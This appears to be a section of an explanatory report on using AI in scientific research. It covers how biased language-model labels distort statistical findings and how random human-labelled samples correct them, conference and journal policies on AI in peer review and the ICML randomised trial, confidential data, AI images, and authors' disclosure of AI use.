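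## How can AI-labelled data be used without distorting the results?

In the Spanish plume study, AI tools sorted 102 articles into in-depth discussions and passing mentions. Other researchers use language models to sort texts on a much larger scale. A political scientist might have a model label 10,000 newspaper articles as critical or uncritical of the government, then use the labels to test statistically whether coverage becomes more critical before elections. At a minute per article, labelling them by hand would take about 167 hours. Checking every label would take about as long, so researchers often compare a few hundred of the model's labels with human labels and use the rest unchecked if the two mostly agree.

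### Why high agreement is not enough

Agreement measures how many labels are wrong, but the result of an analysis also depends on which ones are wrong. Suppose two newspapers each publish 1,000 articles about the government, and 20% of the articles in each are critical. A model labels 95% of the 2,000 articles correctly, and its 100 errors are all uncritical articles labelled as critical.

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B | Difference |
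|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 20% critical | 20% critical | None |
| Model labels, errors split evenly | 25% | 25% | None |
| Model labels, all errors in newspaper B | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

Agreement is 95% in both of the last two rows, but the last one shows a difference that doesn't exist and would be highly significant in a standard statistical test. Labelling more articles would make things worse, because the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong number. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated an analysis with labels that were 90% accurate. Confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time.

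Labelling errors that differ between groups can distort a comparison even if they average zero overall. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a model that scores one group slightly too high and another too low by the same amount, which makes the measured difference between the groups wrong by twice that amount. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a model searches patients' records for adverse events. If it misses more of them among patients who took a drug than in the comparison group, the drug will look safer than it is.

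Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, traced a labelling error to the word "you" and related words. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from news sites that crowd workers had already rated. Among comments the crowd workers considered non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those with none of these words as toxic, compared with 51% of those with four or more. Replies deeper in a conversation address someone more often, so the model flagged more of them. By its labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, but by the crowd workers' ratings it fell by 0.12 points.

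Yue and Vance then replaced "you" with "they" throughout a sample of the comments, which removed two thirds of the false rise. Telling the model that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the false rise larger, and letting the model reason at length before answering made it larger still. Nothing about the labels looked wrong, just as faulty AI-written code can run without an error message.

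### How often do model labels change a finding?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven versions of the prompt for each task, producing 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each one with the human labels and again with every set of model labels. They counted a model's result as wrong if it showed a significant difference that the human labels did not show, missed one that they did show, or reversed its direction.

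Labels from the most capable models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50% of the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference for 26% of the hypotheses where none existed. Where there was a real difference, they missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. More accurate labels tended to lead to fewer wrong conclusions, but in one task, some labels that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

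The results also show how easily a researcher could get the answer she wants. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result may get a false result this way without realising it.

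The 31% is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong. Many of the errors were near the usual threshold for significance, where a tiny change in the estimate can change the conclusion. The team also created about half of the hypotheses by splitting texts according to keywords, and the newest models it tested are from the GPT-4o generation.

But newer models have the same problem. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) used models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 to label American legislators' tweets as civil or uncivil. Republicans appeared less civil than Democrats with all ten combinations of model and prompt, significantly so with eight, but appeared more civil than Democrats when humans did the labelling.

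Many researchers don't look for such errors. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 85 papers that recommended labelling data with language models, and 48 of them disregarded validation.

### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

Researchers can remove this bias without checking every label. They have people label a random sample of the texts, measure how far the model's labels differ from the human ones, and adjust the result accordingly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call their version of this method *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a simple percentage, the calculation is:

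Corrected estimate = mean model label on all texts + mean (human label − model label) on the sample

Suppose a model labels 10,000 articles and classes 30% of them as critical. People then label another 500 articles, drawn at random from the same collection, and class 25% as critical. The model classes 31% of these as critical, because it wrongly labels 8% of the 500 as critical and misses 2%. Its figure for the sample is six percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%.

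The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 500 articles. The standard error, which measures this kind of uncertainty, combines the variation in the model's labels with the variation in its errors:

√(0.21 / 10,000 + 0.0964 / 500) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

Here 0.21 is the variance of the model's labels, and 0.0964 is the variance of the difference between the human and model labels. That difference is zero for 90% of the articles, so it varies less than the human labels, whose variance is 0.1875. Using the human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.9 points.

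| Approach | Human labels | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 0 | 30% | 0.5 points, ignoring the model's errors |
| Human labels only | 500 | 25% | 1.9 points |
| Model labels corrected with human labels | 500 | 24% | 1.5 points |
| Human labels only, with the same precision | 877 | Not applicable | 1.5 points |

The uncorrected estimate looks the most precise but is probably about six points too high. Without AI, people would have to label about 877 articles to match the corrected estimate's precision, so using AI with the correction saves them about 377 labels. At a minute per label, they save a little over six hours, minus the time it takes to write and test the prompt.

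Someone who needs only this level of precision would never have labelled all 10,000 articles by hand, so uncorrected labelling does not really save them the 167 hours it seems to. Reducing the number of hand labels saves more time when each label takes longer. If a doctor needs half an hour to read a patient's record, 377 fewer labels save nearly 190 hours.

To compare groups, the researcher has to measure the model's errors in each group separately. In the two-newspaper example, the model's figures are five points too high on average, but subtracting five points from both would leave the false difference in place. A separate sample from each newspaper would show an error of about zero for newspaper A and ten points for newspaper B, and subtracting those errors would remove the false difference. Yue and Vance found that a standard correction based only on the model's overall error rates more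 than doubled the false rise in toxicity, to 2.02 points per level.

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, extends the idea to regression, which relates the labels to several variables at once. A statistical model first learns from the human-labelled texts how to predict a human label from the AI label and other information. Each text then gets a corrected label:

Corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of selection

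The second part applies only to texts that people have labelled. Suppose they label a random 5% of the texts, and one of these has a predicted label of 1 and a human label of 0. Its corrected label is 1 − 1/0.05, or −19. This number is meaningless as a label for that one text, but it also accounts for similar errors among the 95% of texts that nobody checked. On average the errors cancel out, so the researcher can run the regression on the corrected labels.

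This correction works however biased the AI labels are, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling. It fails if the researcher labels the easiest or most recent texts instead. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera applied the method to random samples of the legislators' tweets, it brought every model's estimate to within about 0.02 of the result from the full set of human labels.

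### When do the model's labels help?

If the model is often wrong, an estimate that uses its corrected labels can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. In the example with 500 human labels, the corrected estimate has a larger standard error when the model disagrees with people on more than about 18% of the articles.

A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the model's labels a weight:

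Estimate = human mean on the sample + weight × (model mean on all texts − model mean on the sample)

A weight of one gives the simple correction, and a weight of zero leaves only the human estimate. In the example, the best weight is about 0.68. The estimate becomes 25% + 0.68 × (30% − 31%), or 24.3%, and the standard error falls to 1.3 percentage points. The 500 human labels then give the same precision as about 1,100 would without the model. If the model disagreed with people on 4% of the articles instead of 10%, even the simple correction would let 500 human labels match the precision of about 1,900.

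Tests on real data have had mixed results. Egami and colleagues used GPT-3 to label bills from the US Congress and found that their method reduced the typical error by 14% compared with human labels alone. When GPT-3 was given five examples, rather than none, the reduction was 31%. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two correction methods on four datasets. On average, both were more accurate than human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on one dataset it was less accurate than human labels alone, and the team could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

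For the legislators' tweets, the model labels added no precision. When people labelled 10% of the tweets, their labels alone gave a confidence interval 0.25 wide. Adding corrected labels from the best single model widened the interval to 0.30, and adding those from the worst widened it to 0.46. Combining three models brought it back to about 0.25.

Baumann and colleagues also found that, across their tasks, using 1,000 human labels and no AI led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, less often than any method that used model labels. Corrections greatly reduced false findings but missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did.

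Correction is more promising when there are far more texts than people could read, and when researchers choose carefully which ones people label. Yue and Vance developed a method that is more likely to select comments for labelling if they strongly affect the result and are hard to predict, with a known chance of selecting each one. With 1,000 to 8,000 human-labelled comments, its confidence intervals were about three quarters as wide as those of design-based supervised learning. Narrowing the intervals that much by enlarging the sample would take nearly 1.8 times as many labels. A thousand labelled comments, fewer than one in a thousand of the total, were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity.

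Researchers can estimate in advance how many human labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this and warns that treating model labels as human labels leads researchers to plan samples that are too small.

### Fixing, recording and repeating the analysis

A researcher who chooses the model and prompt before seeing any results can't pick the combination that gives the answer she hoped for. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices publicly in advance, along with the hypotheses, and reporting every combination tried. This takes little time, but a model chosen in advance can still be biased, so the study also needs a human-labelled sample. The researcher should refine the prompt on texts outside that sample, because the model will probably look more accurate on texts she used to improve the prompt.

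Other people can repeat the labelling only if they know exactly how it was done. Companies update and withdraw models, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that some versions with "latest" in their name change without notice. They advise researchers to record the exact version, the full prompt, the settings and the date of access. They also prefer models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, because researchers can save a copy and run it years later. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling give similar advice, which *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) follows. They accept closed models only with good reason and recommend rerunning the labelling over time to see how much it varies.

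Even a saved model may not produce identical labels every time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest running it repeatedly and accepting a replication if its results fall within a range set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average. In one of their tasks, Gemma 4's labels were highly repeatable but not very accurate, with three runs scoring 0.513, 0.512 and 0.514 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

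Repeating the analysis with other models can reveal that a finding depends on the model, and it takes mostly computing time. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that models err in different directions, so switching models halfway through a project could reverse its conclusion. Varying the prompt can similarly reveal that a finding depends on the prompt's wording. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes taking a majority vote across different wordings, which multiplies the running time and cost by ten.

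However, models can share an error, as they did in the Spanish plume study. All ten analyses of the legislators' tweets pointed in the same wrong direction, so a researcher who repeated her analysis with other models would have become more confident in a false finding. Across pairs of the five best language models in that study, both models got wrong an average of 52% of the tweets that at least one of them got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 13%.

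### When there is no single right label

Correction methods treat the human label as the truth. That is reasonable if the question is whether an article mentions a tax rise, but less so if it is whether a speech is emotional. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used 13 models to repeat labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three, all doctoral students, labelled the same 100 texts per study using the same written rules. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

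| | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and models (without the oldest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies where people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies where people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Most models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and the texts that divided the models were often the ones that divided people. Unclear rules caused part of the disagreement. When the team rewrote the rules for one study, agreement among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose.

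The students had deliberately not been trained and had not discussed difficult cases, so an experienced team would probably have agreed more. Similar agreement also doesn't make the model's errors harmless, because they may be correlated with the variable under study, as with "you" in the news comments. But the results suggest that researchers should check the rules before blaming the model for a disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree, since these are the most likely to reveal unclear rules. Researchers still need a separate random sample to estimate the error rate.

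For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 22% of articles are clearly critical and another 6% could reasonably be read either way, the share of critical articles is between 22% and 28%. To save time, people judge only a random subset for ambiguity, and the researcher uses disagreement between models to help estimate ambiguity in the rest.

Interviews are harder still, because the meaning of a remark can depend on the rest of the conversation and on the purpose of the study. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that models applied many themes too often and that their errors were not random. Those models are now old, but *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) reports a similar problem in a health research project, where models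 emphasised what clinics were doing well and underreported the barriers they faced. Someone who relied on such summaries might conclude that a programme was running smoothly when staff had described serious difficulties.

The health researchers compared the models' coding of six interviews with manual coding before using the method on the rest. They also asked each question twice, once with examples and once without, because the models followed the examples too closely. Six interviews can reveal an obvious problem, but they are too few to show whether errors are more common at some clinics than at others.

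*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find doubtful AI labels for people to review. The researchers had a model code the same interviews with 72 mathematics teachers several times and compared the results with codes that people had agreed on. Repetition improved accuracy only a little, but it helped identify passages that the model coded inconsistently. Reviewing only those passages takes much less time than reviewing every passage, but it misses errors that the model repeats each time.

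Some teams say they save a lot of time even with validation. In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum (2026) describe how Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses language models to classify documents and extract data from hundreds of millions of publications. Staff there used to spend months writing data-cleaning scripts and developing guides for human labellers. They now spend weeks or even days testing prompts and validating the output. The article doesn't give error rates or the share of the remaining time spent on validation.

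The model could plausibly save a lot of time in this case, because the center needs data on every publication, which a hand-labelled sample could not provide. A random sample of 500 records also measures the model's overall error rate about as precisely in a collection of 100 million as in one of 10,000. Validation therefore takes a smaller share of the time saved as the collection grows.

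## Does limiting AI to certain tasks reduce risk without losing the gains?

Researchers can use a random sample to correct AI labels because they have thousands of labels and can usually agree on the right ones. Someone interpreting a single experiment or refereeing a single paper has nothing to sample, so many rules exclude AI from such work. These task limits allow AI for tasks such as grammar, formatting and short scripts, where its output is easy to check or little depends on it. They exclude it from tasks that require judgement or involve confidential material, such as choosing studies, interpreting results, refereeing and handling personal data.

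Limiting AI to certain tasks adds no checking time, and it can increase the total time saved if it excludes tasks where missed errors waste more time than AI saves. But it preserves the gains only if most of them come from the permitted tasks.

### Where researchers report gains

The software engineering researchers who proposed safeguards in 2025 also said where AI helped them. The table compares their answers with the limits researchers tend to favour.

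| Task | Share of AI users who said it helps | Do limits usually allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing research tools and scripts | 78% | Yes |
| Writing manuscripts | 73% | Editing yes, drafting less often |
| Administrative work | 72% | Yes, unless it involves personal data |
| Labelling data | 70% | Only under conditions |
| Brainstorming | 51% | Disputed |

Most of the gains come from tasks that such limits allow. The scientists in OpenAI's survey also reported their largest speedup for research software, so someone who mostly programs would lose very little under a typical limit. A historian who uses AI to get through a large archive, or a sociologist with thousands of interview passages to label, would lose much more.

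Permitted tasks also carry risks. Nearly every list of acceptable uses includes writing scripts, yet the script that put the brain scans in the wrong order ran without an error message. A better criterion would be whether the researcher can independently check the output, whatever the task. But that leaves the decision to the researcher, who wants to save time, while a list of forbidden tasks is easy to state and follow.

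### Rules for peer reviewers

Limits are especially common in peer review, where manuscripts are confidential and authors expect an expert to judge their work. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared the 2025 and 2026 rules of computing conferences and a few journals, and found four types.

| What reviewers may do with AI | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ICML 2025, CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 |
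| Edit their own text | CHI, *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Also get help with background or concepts | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
| No task ruled out, but they must disclose all use | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

Rules of the same type can differ on confidentiality. CHI forbids reviewers from giving any part of a paper to a language model, while *Nature* objects only if the tool is unsecured or public. According to *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), the publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they have written, but doesn't let them share the manuscript with it.

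ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, replaced its ban with two policies in 2026. The conservative policy barred reviewers from using language models at all. The permissive one let them ask a model to explain concepts, find related work and polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper, name its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. Explaining is hard to separate from summarising, because a reviewer who asks a model to explain the method and then the results ends up with something close to a summary.

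Authors could insist on the conservative policy if any who also reviewed were willing to follow it themselves, and they did so for 29.4% of papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that a single rule would have alienated a large part of the community. Of 74 past reviewers who answered one of their surveys, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use.

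### What difference did the ban make?

ICML also ran a randomised trial on papers whose authors accepted either policy. It moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated the quality of the reviews. In the table, zero is a chair's average rating, and the scale runs from −2.5 to 2.5.

| Outcome | AI banned | Limited use allowed |
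|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence of reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Average quality rating | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and quality were statistically significant, and both were small. Length may explain about half of the difference in quality, since chairs tended to rate longer reviews higher. In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned individual reviewers to a policy and compared reviews of the same paper. Reviews under the permissive policy were again slightly longer, but chairs rated them no better.

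So the ban only slightly reduced review quality, and limited use did no visible harm to decisions. The trial did not measure the reviews' accuracy or the time they took, though saving time is the main benefit a ban would remove. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 76.3% of the reviewers who had used AI said it reduced the time they spent, while 12.5% said it increased it, and 76.2% said it made their reviews better. The area chairs' ratings give little support to the claimed improvement in quality, which is a reason to be careful with the reported time savings too.

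### Do reviewers obey?

Many reviewers in the trial broke whichever of the two rules they were given. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. About 24% had asked AI for ideas for feedback or questions, 16% for an outline or part of the review, and 15% about the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% had used AI to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention.

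The true rates may be higher, because Kim and colleagues excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught breaking the ban, and reviewers with awards for good work were overrepresented among respondents. Still, the ban had an effect. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers said they had used AI, about four times the share under the ban.

AI-detection software suggests a smaller effect. Among randomly assigned reviewers, it classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. The share was highest, at 59%, among reviewers who had asked for the ban. Such software makes mistakes, and people who ask for a ban probably use AI less anyway, but it makes sense that people are more likely to follow a rule they have chosen.

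ICML punished the violations it could confirm. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers used language models in 795 reviews despite agreeing not to. The conference removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers by 398 of these reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having their own work considered. The 506 were under 5% of the reviewers subject to the ban, compared with the 22.5% who admitted using AI in the survey, so most violations probably went unpunished.

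Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use of AI often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Many respondents wanted the conference to assign each reviewer fewer papers, better matched to their expertise, which would give reviewers less reason to break the rules. Others asked for worked examples of acceptable use.

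### Bans or partial limits?

Supporters of a complete ban argue that reviewers who are allowed to use AI for some tasks tend to start using it for others. A reviewer who may ask a model to explain a theorem can easily go on to ask whether the theorem matters, and nobody else sees the conversation. About 12% of the reviewers who had not used AI objected in principle, saying that refereeing is a task for people however capable the models become. Several said they owed authors the kind of reading they would want for their own papers.

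Opponents reply that an unenforceable ban mainly burdens honest reviewers, who give up the help while others quietly use it. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. Opponents argue that conferences should instead judge the review and hold the reviewer responsible for every claim in it. But a fluent review can contain errors that an area chair who has not studied the paper won't notice.

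Partial limits can be hard to enforce. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, concluded that organisers cannot reliably enforce rules that let reviewers use AI only to polish their reviews without accusing some who obeyed them. PREreview, a platform for reviews of preprints, expects people to write their own reviews, but Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, says it wants to make AI use clear to readers without punishing reviewers.

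Conferences could also provide the AI tool themselves. NeurIPS set up an experiment in 2026 with reviewers and authors who agreed to take part. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns the reviewer to work without AI, to use the conference's own model freely, or to use it with structured guidance. The system records every exchange, so the organisers can see what reviewers ask for. A reviewer could still open another chatbot, but has less reason to if they already have an approved tool.

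### AI comments on human reviews

Reviewers can also write the review first and let AI comment on it afterwards. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this at ICLR 2025, an AI conference. They randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, an AI system checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore.

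In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to one the paper did not already answer, about Llama 3 and a particular dataset.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement was smaller. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

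This use of AI avoids much of the risk because reviewers reach their own judgement before they see any suggestions. They adopted only 17.7% of the suggestions, so they weren't accepting whatever the system proposed, although some reviewers may never have read the suggestions. The conference gave the papers to the model, so reviewers didn't have to upload them to a service they chose themselves.

However, this limit keeps only part of the benefit, because the system improves the quality of reviews but doesn't save reviewers time. Running it took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, but reviewers had already done all their usual work and then spent extra time on revisions.

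Authors can get similar help before they submit. In January 2026, ICML offered them AI feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour, and kept it separate from peer review. This raises fewer confidentiality questions because authors can choose to share their own unpublished work.

### Confidential data

Suppose a researcher has interviewed 40 nurses about mistakes at work and pastes the transcripts into a chatbot to find common themes. The company that runs the chatbot receives the full text and her questions. Depending on the contract, it may store the text, let staff read some of it or use it to train later models. A security breach could expose any stored text. Deleting the names helps, but a colleague might still recognise a nurse from the ward and the date. If the consent form promised that only the research team would see the transcripts, the researcher has broken that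 promise even if nothing leaks.

Generative AI tools can also expose unpublished ideas. The physicist Sonia Contera told the European Science-Media Hub that scientists who put proposals into these tools are giving away their intellectual property, often without knowing the terms. In its guidelines, the European Commission advises researchers not to use generative AI in sensitive activities such as peer review.

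Some rules allow outside services that meet certain conditions. ICML's permissive policy required tools that do not train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it, as many institutional subscriptions do. The organisers conceded that they could not realistically enforce this requirement. Reviewers in the survey who named the tools they had used seldom gave enough detail to show whether those tools met the conditions.

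A safer option is to run a model on one's own computers, so that the text never leaves them. Maiya (2025), in *Generative AI for FFRDCs*, recommends this for sensitive documents at federally funded research centres in the United States, and describes free software for doing so that can summarise documents, extract information and sort survey responses, even without an internet connection. Maiya says AI can cut the time needed to sort survey responses from weeks to minutes, but this estimate excludes the time people need to check the results.

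The main constraint is memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces this to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. A model with 8 billion weights compressed the same way needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. But smaller models tend to make more mistakes, and in the study of AI labels in social science they led to wrong conclusions more often.

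A local model also takes time to set up. If setup takes 30 hours and five people in a laboratory each save an hour a week, they recover the time in six weeks. A doctoral student who would save 20 hours on a single set of interviews loses ten overall, and may have to buy a better computer as well. Universities can spread the work and expense by running one model for everybody. Before relying on a local model, a researcher can test it and a leading commercial one on the same public texts and compare both with human labels. This shows how much quality she would lose by using the local model, and it exposes no confidential data.

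### Images

Journals have also set limits on AI-generated images. In June 2023, *Nature* announced that it would not publish photographs, videos or illustrations made wholly or partly with generative AI, except in articles about AI itself. Its editors wanted to verify where images come from, which the tools did not allow. They also raised concerns about attribution, consent and copyright, because developers had trained the tools on other people's pictures. *PNAS* also has rules on AI images, which the retracted commentary on the ageing brain broke.

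The case for banning AI-generated images is strongest when an image serves as evidence. A microscope photograph records how particular cells looked, but an image generator can produce an equally convincing picture of cells that never existed, and a reader who sees only the finished picture may be unable to tell the difference. An explanatory diagram is less risky because an expert can compare it with what is already known, although a misplaced label can still mislead students.

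Most researchers probably lose little time under a ban on generated images, because they can still ask a language model for code that draws a graph from their data. Anyone with the data and the code can rerun it and compare the result. The ban is a greater loss for researchers who can neither draw nor pay an illustrator, which may be one reason the Danish researchers disagreed so much about images.

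### Writing in a second language

Limits on using AI for writing burden some people far more than others. Agarwal and colleagues' surveys of past ICML reviewers suggested that about 40% would be hampered without AI help with their writing and might stop reviewing. Most researchers think AI benefits non-native English speakers, including 91% of the software engineers who used it. If a ban drives away reviewers who rely on this help, the conference loses their expertise, and the remaining reviewers have more papers to read.

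Reviewers who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, because they cannot tell whether the authors chose and would defend each claim. The statement doesn't oppose AI in science or AI help with writing in general. But if a chemist drafts a careful paper in Portuguese and has a model translate it, the prose could look generated even though every claim is hers. Some funders also restrict AI-written applications, which could put her at a disadvantage.

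Rules that allow AI to edit text but not to make judgements preserve most of this benefit. But a less fluent writer may not notice when an edit changes the meaning of a sentence. In the ICML survey, reviewers with more experience of working in English were more likely to say that they had checked AI output extremely carefully. A less fluent reviewer can use her word processor to mark every difference between her draft and the edited text. She then has to check only the sentences that the model changed, and she can reject any whose new meaning she is unsure of.

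## Do disclosure rules and penalties change behaviour?

Most journals let authors use AI to edit their prose but ask them to disclose it. Writing the disclosure takes a few minutes, and it helps reviewers more when it is specific. Reviewers learn almost nothing from "We used AI in preparing this paper", but if they read "A language model wrote the script that merges the patient records, and we tested it on 20 made-up patients", they can ask whether anyone counted the real patients after the merge. Some organisations go further and suspend authors who submit unchecked AI output, or limit how much each researcher can submit.

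### What the rules require

In 2023 two bodies that set standards for journals, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, ruled that AI cannot be an author and that authors must disclose its use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, classified the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. In January 2025, 3,556 (70%) allowed AI but required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI use, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%.

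In March 2024 the European Commission published guidelines, since updated, on using generative AI in research. It asks researchers to name the tools they used substantially and explain how they used them. Interpreting data and forming hypotheses count as substantial uses, but basic help with writing does not. The guidelines are not binding. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds biomedical research, has more power because it can reject applications. In September 2025 it began limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year, and it said it would not consider applications largely written by AI.

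The preprint server arXiv requires authors to report significant use of generative AI and holds them responsible for everything in the paper, including anything AI generated. In May 2026 it announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output, and in October it capped submissions.

### Do authors disclose?

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, about 0.1%, that disclosed AI help with writing. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. By then, they estimated actual AI use at roughly 17%, about 40 times the disclosed share.

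The estimate of actual use comes from word frequencies. Suppose the word "intricate" appears in 1% of abstracts that people write unaided and 11% of those that AI writes. If it appears in 3% of this year's abstracts, AI probably wrote about a fifth of them, because 80% × 1% + 20% × 11% = 3%. He and Bu's main method applies a similar principle to many words at once, and three other methods showed the same upward trend.

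Their count of disclosures is probably too low, because it covers only statements in the methods and acknowledgements. Some journals want a separate statement before the references, or a declaration in the submission system that readers never see. Many authors may also have used AI only to polish sentences and thought this did not need disclosing. But even if the search missed three in four statements, about 90% of the AI use would still have gone undeclared.

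The study's title suggests that the policies failed, because AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. But nearly all the policies allow AI for writing and editing, so it is fairer to judge them by whether they lead to disclosure. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so this gives no sign that the policies helped. The evidence is thin, however, because He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and a paper can take many months to appear.

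*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites another low figure, a finding that 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model. Yet in Springer Nature's survey, 70% of medical researchers said they always disclosed AI use. Perhaps conscientious people were more likely to answer the survey, or respondents did not count the small tasks they most often use AI for.

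The survey of eating disorder researchers supports the second explanation. Of the 110 who used AI for research, 102 said they always or often checked its output, but 75 had never disclosed using it. Linardon and colleagues asked these 75 why, and they could choose more than one reason.

| Reason for not disclosing | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|
| The use was too minor to be worth disclosing | 60.0% |
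| They did not think it was necessary | 56.0% |
| They were unsure how or where to disclose it | 18.7% |
| The journal, conference or funder did not require it | 17.3% |
| They worried about how others would see it | 16.0% |
| They did not think of it until after publication | 2.7% |

Another 17.3% gave a different reason, and six people said they had not yet published anything involving AI. Many uses were indeed minor, since 72.7% of users had AI proofread their writing. But 46 had also used it to write or debug code for data analysis, where an error can change the result. Only 35 people had disclosed any use, so at least 11 of those 46 had never done so.

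By the same arithmetic, at least 67 people often or always checked AI output but had never disclosed using it. Editors therefore can't assume that authors who don't disclose using AI have been careless with it.

Unclear rules may also stop people from using AI at all. Of the 48 respondents who did not use it for research, 20 gave a lack of policies or unclear guidelines as a reason. Castellacci and colleagues cite a larger survey of 6,215 researchers, in which 70% named legal uncertainty as the main barrier to adopting AI and 85% wanted guidance from regulators. Clear rules could therefore increase the benefits of AI as well as reduce its risks.

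### Does honesty cost trust?

Authors may also not disclose AI use because admitting it makes them look worse. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published thirteen experiments in which participants judged people and organisations that had or had not disclosed using AI for work ranging from communications to data analysis and art. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed less, even when disclosure was mandatory. They had even less trust in those whose AI use was exposed by someone else.

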